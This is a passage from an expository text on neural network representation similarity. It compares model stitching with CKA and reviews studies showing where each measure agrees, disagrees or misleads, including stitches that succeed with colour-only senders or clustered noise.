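6. Measure the error on new inputs and subtract the receiver's own error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

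A penalty of zero or less means that the sender's early layers can replace the receiver's without loss. The stitch is usually linear. In a convolutional network it mixes the channels in the same way at every position in the image, so it can't move information between positions. A more powerful stitch could learn the task by itself, which would give any sender a low penalty. To check that their stitch wasn't doing this, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, especially in late layers.

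The switch networks A and B can be stitched together without errors, even though their hidden layers have a CKA of 0.04. The stitch from A to B puts the sum of A's two units into B's first unit and 0 into its second. B then subtracts twice its second unit from its first, which gives the correct answer for every input. But the stitch doesn't reproduce B's hidden layer. When both switches are on, B's own units are at 2 and 1, while the stitched ones are both at 0. CKA between the stitched activations and B's own is only 0.10.

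### Where stitching and CKA disagree

Bansal and colleagues found that stitching together image classifiers with the same design but different random starts raised error by at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. CKA between these networks varied widely and was sometimes close to 0. The researchers also compared a network trained on labels with one trained by SimCLR, which learns from images without labels. CKA between the two ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching them never raised error by more than 3 points.

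Stitching is unaffected by activity that the receiving network doesn't use, which explains much of the disagreement between stitching and CKA. If we add 1,000 units with random activity to a layer, its CKA with the original layer falls, but a stitch can give the new units weights of zero. Some of the lowest CKA scores that Bansal and colleagues mention come from very large networks with block structure, where a few extreme images can determine the score.

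Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, measured CKA while training a stitch. They started with the linear map that brought the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's, then trained it to improve the receiver's outputs. As the outputs improved, CKA between the stitched activations and the receiver's own fell. The share of variance explained by regression also fell, but it had to, because the starting map was already the closest fit.

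The closest fit often performed much worse than the trained stitch, and at several layers accuracy collapsed. The closest fit mainly matches directions with high variance, but a small error in a direction that separates two classes can reduce accuracy more than a large error elsewhere. Csiszárik and colleagues confirmed this by limiting the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Accuracy was higher with dimensions chosen for the task than with those that explained the most variance.

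They also stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy was almost unchanged. For comparison, successful stitches between separately trained networks of two designs had average CKA scores of 0.92 and 0.88. Ordinary training may rarely have this effect, and the same caveat applies to Davari and colleagues' manipulated networks.

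A high CKA can also accompany a large change in behaviour. Csiszárik and colleagues cite a study of networks that learned several tasks in turn, in which CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped drastically. This may be because CKA ignores rotation. If further training rotates a layer's activations, the CKA between the old and new activations stays at 1, but the output weights learned for the earlier tasks no longer match the activations.

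Some theory supports the expectation that similar representations are interchangeable once a stitch has lined them up. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the alignment of two models' Gram matrices can bound the error after stitching. Almudévar and Ortega found a similar one-way relation with their own measure, which compares the information in two layers. As the score approached 1, so did the probability that the layers supported nearly equal accuracy, but nearly equal accuracy was also common at low scores. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two networks can't perform the same task.

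### When stitching misleads

Successful stitching doesn't establish that two networks represent the same things. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that, in small image networks, a late layer of the sender could often replace a much earlier layer of the receiver with high accuracy. If stitching required matching representations, the late layer would have to resemble the much earlier one. They suggest that the stitch instead finds different activations that happen to produce the right answers, as it does with the switch networks.

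Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks that they knew used different features. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained one network to recognise only the digit and another only the colour. They then trained the stitch, the layer connecting the two networks, on images in which each digit always had its own background colour. The colour network's early layers could replace the digit network's at every point they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

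Smith and colleagues used plain coloured images without digits, which ruled out the possibility that the colour network was passing on information about shape without using it. They took a receiver trained only on grey digits and trained the stitch to map each colour to a particular digit. Accuracy was 100% at every layer, compared with the receiver's 99% on real digits.

They then removed the sender and gave the stitch random noise arranged in clusters, one for each class. This worked at every layer of the digit network. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, it failed at the two earliest points, with accuracy below 5%, but reached 97% at the third and 100% after that, higher than the receiver's 76% on real photographs. In another experiment, an ImageNet network replaced all but the final step of a network that recognises birdsong.

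The reason is probably that a linear map can send ten cluster centres to any ten places, provided that no centre is a weighted sum of the others. The stitch can therefore move each cluster to where the receiving network gives the desired output. In support of this, Smith and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they widened each cluster until the clusters overlapped. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it classified every 7 as an 8 and every 8 as a 9, most easily in the later layers.

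Some pairs of networks cannot be stitched successfully. One sender was trained on images with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape. When it was stitched to an ordinary ImageNet network, the combined network reached at most 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for the receiver alone. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was because the sender was a weaker network to begin with. Bansal and colleagues' untrained senders also failed. Successful stitching is therefore reasonable evidence that the sender separates the classes in a way a linear map can use, but it does not show which features the sender uses to separate them.

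It is also doubtful whether stitching can show that one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues found that early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. They saw this as an advantage of stitching over CKA, which gives the same score in both directions. But Smith and colleagues found pairs in which each network seemed to improve the other, and a network that improved when they stitched it to itself, so some of the improvement evidently comes from the stitch.

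Smith and colleagues didn't test CKA, which might not have done better. If two layers each place ten equally large classes in tight clusters, all equally far apart, their centred Gram matrices are nearly proportional and CKA is close to 1. Random points in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart. Clusters of noise could therefore have a very high CKA with a network that separates its classes well, much as the networks that relied on a single pixel got high RSA scores.

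*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the failure occurs because standard stitching doesn't account for which input changes each network ignores. The colour network responds in the same way when the digit changes, and the digit network doesn't, but this difference doesn't show up when the stitch is trained on images where colour and digit always agree. The paper also proposes a stricter training goal, in which the stitch has to reproduce the activity of the receiver's later layers, up to the last hidden one, as well as its answers. This is a compromise between training on answers alone, which can be too lenient, and matching activations at the stitch itself, which can penalise differences that the later layers would ignore.
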